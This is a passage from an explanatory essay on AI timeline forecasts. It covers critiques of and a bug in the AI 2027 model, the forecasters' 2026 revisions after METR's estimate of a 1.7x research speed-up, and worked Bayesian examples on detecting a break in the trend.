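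titotal thought the model had too many free choices as well. The full curve needed about nine adjustable numbers, and METR had 11 data points. To show the danger, titotal fitted two curves with only three constants each. They were almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves with different but plausible-sounding stories put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

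Lifland and his colleagues traced much of the poor fit to a bug. They estimated that AI was multiplying the speed of research by 1.1 and that a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5. Halfway between the two, their code used

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

They had meant to apply the same calculation to the gain above 1, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The intended formula never falls below 1, however far back it goes, and it predicts much less help from AI on the way to a superhuman coder. Fixing the bug delayed the median arrival by about nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, moved the median under Lifland's assumptions from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

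The group kept the super-exponential curve and said it should have given that curve more than 45%. One of titotal's sharpest objections was that the curve reaches infinity on the same date even if the starting horizon is a nanosecond. The group answered that an AI with such a short horizon would also take much longer over its first doubling, so the whole curve should shift to a later date. This is fair, but it doesn't justify the 10%. With the bug fixed, the super-exponential curve fitted the past much better. The group admitted this was luck, because nobody had checked before publication.

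They also disagreed about what such models are good for. titotal objects to people basing life decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor a good record, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The group replied that the alternative is intuition alone, and that someone deciding whether to start law school relies on a forecast of AI progress even if they never put a number on it. An explicit model has the clear advantage that a critic can find a nine-month error in published code but not in a hunch. But it can also make a guess look like a measurement, as the fixed 10% did.

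### The opposite error

In its next model, the *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the AI Futures Project forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than in its *AI 2027* model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The results for 2025 seemed to support the later forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had been at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July.

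By spring the group was already moving its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After seeing new data from METR, Kokotajlo changed his estimate of how quickly time horizons were doubling from every 5.5 months to every 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the second change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

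In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They now preferred to estimate the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, subtract 1, and extrapolate the result exponentially. A rise from 1.2× to 1.4× counts as one doubling, and so does a rise from 1.4× to 1.8×. Their forecast dates moved only slightly, and they felt somewhat more confident in them.

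METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, or about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, which was the most aggressive. The new figure was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

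Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected slower progress. In August 2025, he calculated that models would need about four more years to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability if horizons doubled every 170 days. He thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially around then. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in 2026 after several models had beaten his expectations, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

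In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that by April AI was making engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt's reasoning resembles Cotra's calculation in reverse, with better algorithms supplying perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, so the method probably wasn't the problem. Either AI's help grew enormously between April and October, or METR's estimate is too high.

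Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. He finds the general surprise hard to excuse, because the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5× or more six weeks earlier.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that underestimates were common. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest behind, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, as did Todd himself. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and assuming that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have worked well. But anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast, so this comparison can't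 show whose forecasts to trust if it slows.

A forecast can be right about what drives progress and still get the date wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's influential forecast from the early 2020s, which correctly predicted that AI would improve as developers scaled up computing power. The forecast's central estimate for human-level AI was the 2050s, which no longer seems plausible.

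### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues now focus on a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

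| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported gains in productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
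| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a runaway software loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the existing model that reach 1.7× in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the rows is less reassuring because several of the methods rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error there would affect them together. The last method runs the model many times with randomly chosen inputs and keeps only the runs that match the inferred speed-up. Such a speed-up was very unlikely under the August model, so the remaining runs have unusual combinations of inputs. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2× in May, the predicted date moved later.

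The rate of change matters as much as the current level. If AI's contribution rose from 1.2× in May to 1.7× in November, the gain above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. At that rate, AI would make progress ten times as fast about 12 months after November. This would take eight months if the May figure was 1.1×, and 18 if it was 1.3×. Nobody can measure the May figure precisely enough to distinguish these cases. The group also could not firmly establish why its earlier model had failed, which is another reason to keep the range of dates wide.

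Mowshowitz (2026) likewise warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in acceleration can change dates dramatically. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's findings, but he also thinks it is clearly a mistake to dismiss the possibility of superintelligence in 2027. He reports that Paul Christiano, who used to argue that AI would speed up growth in visible stages, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

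Tadepalli (2026) gives a more sceptical reply in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable doing so. He thinks extra compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration, in which case AI accounts for less of it. He also argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields to outdo experts in them, and METR's assessment provides no evidence about how long that would take.

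In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to do all AI research much sooner than he did before, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute. The evidence greatly strengthened his belief that better models provide more research labour. It also counts against the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless, but he thinks such a shortage could still appear later.

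### Turning the evidence into odds

Bayes' rule can combine a base rate with new evidence, by multiplying the old odds by how much likelier the evidence is if there has been a break. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that training efficiency has broken upward in the past year. The base-rate methods gave yearly chances of about 3% to 14% for a break in either direction, so 10% for an upward break already makes some allowance for AI's growing role in research. The forecaster then sees a jump in the pace of capability scores. If there has been a break, such a jump has a 60% chance of appearing. If there hasn't, it has a 12% chance, because noisy scores or training aimed at the benchmarks could also produce it. The evidence is five times likelier if the break is real. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, which become 5 to 9, so the new probability is

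5 / (5 + 9) ≈ 36%.

These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on both.

| Starting chance | Evidence 2× likelier with a break | 5× likelier | 10× likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 13% | 24% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 71% |
| 40% | 57% | 77% | 87% |

Someone who fully trusted the August model would have given under a 4% chance that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7× or more. Evidence five times as likely with such a speed-up as without it would raise 4% to only 17%, and reaching even odds would take evidence 24 times as likely. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall acceleration of 1.3×, so its public evidence is probably too weak to reach even odds. Lifland and colleagues could reasonably conclude that their model had been wrong and give its 4% little weight. But running the model as if 1.7× were known exactly leaves out the chance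 that the estimate is too high.

A second piece of evidence should count in full only if it is independent of the first. Suppose Anthropic's staff also report large gains, and such reports would also be five times more likely if the break were real. Multiplying the odds by both factors raises the probability from 10% to 74%. But if the same enthusiasm for new models affects both the choice of benchmarks and the staff's answers, the second factor might be only 1.5, which would raise the probability to just 45%.

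The forecaster divides the probability among the four shapes of break by giving each its own starting chance and likelihood. In the table below, the starting chances add up to 10%. The evidence is only twice as likely under a one-time jump as under no break, because scores for Anthropic's later internal models did not fall back to the old slope. The other three shapes predict nearly the same scores for the first year, so the evidence is six times as likely under each of them as under no break. The average factor, weighted by the starting chances, is again five.

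| Shape | Starting chance | Factor | Chance after the evidence | If the pace is still double a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 90% | 1 | 64% | 19% |
| One-time jump | 2.5% | 2 | 4% | 1% |
| Temporary speed-up | 4% | 6 | 17% | 21% |
| Permanently faster exponential | 2.5% | 6 | 11% | 51% |
| Super-exponential growth | 1% | 6 | 4% | 8% |

Each figure in the fourth column is the starting chance multiplied by its factor, then divided by the sum of these products. The evidence makes all three lasting or gradual shapes more likely but doesn't change their likelihood relative to one another. A forecaster who finds the case for a strong feedback loop convincing might start with 4% for super-exponential growth and 1% for a temporary speed-up. The same evidence would then raise the chance of super-exponential growth to 17%, and scores from the first year could not show which forecaster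 was right.

Another year of data would help much more. The last column assumes that a pace still close to double has an 80% chance under a permanently faster exponential, 30% under super-exponential growth (which would probably have exceeded double by then), 20% under a temporary speed-up and 5% under each of the other two explanations. If the pace did stay close to double, a permanently faster exponential would become the most likely explanation. A return to the old pace would favour a temporary speed-up or no break.
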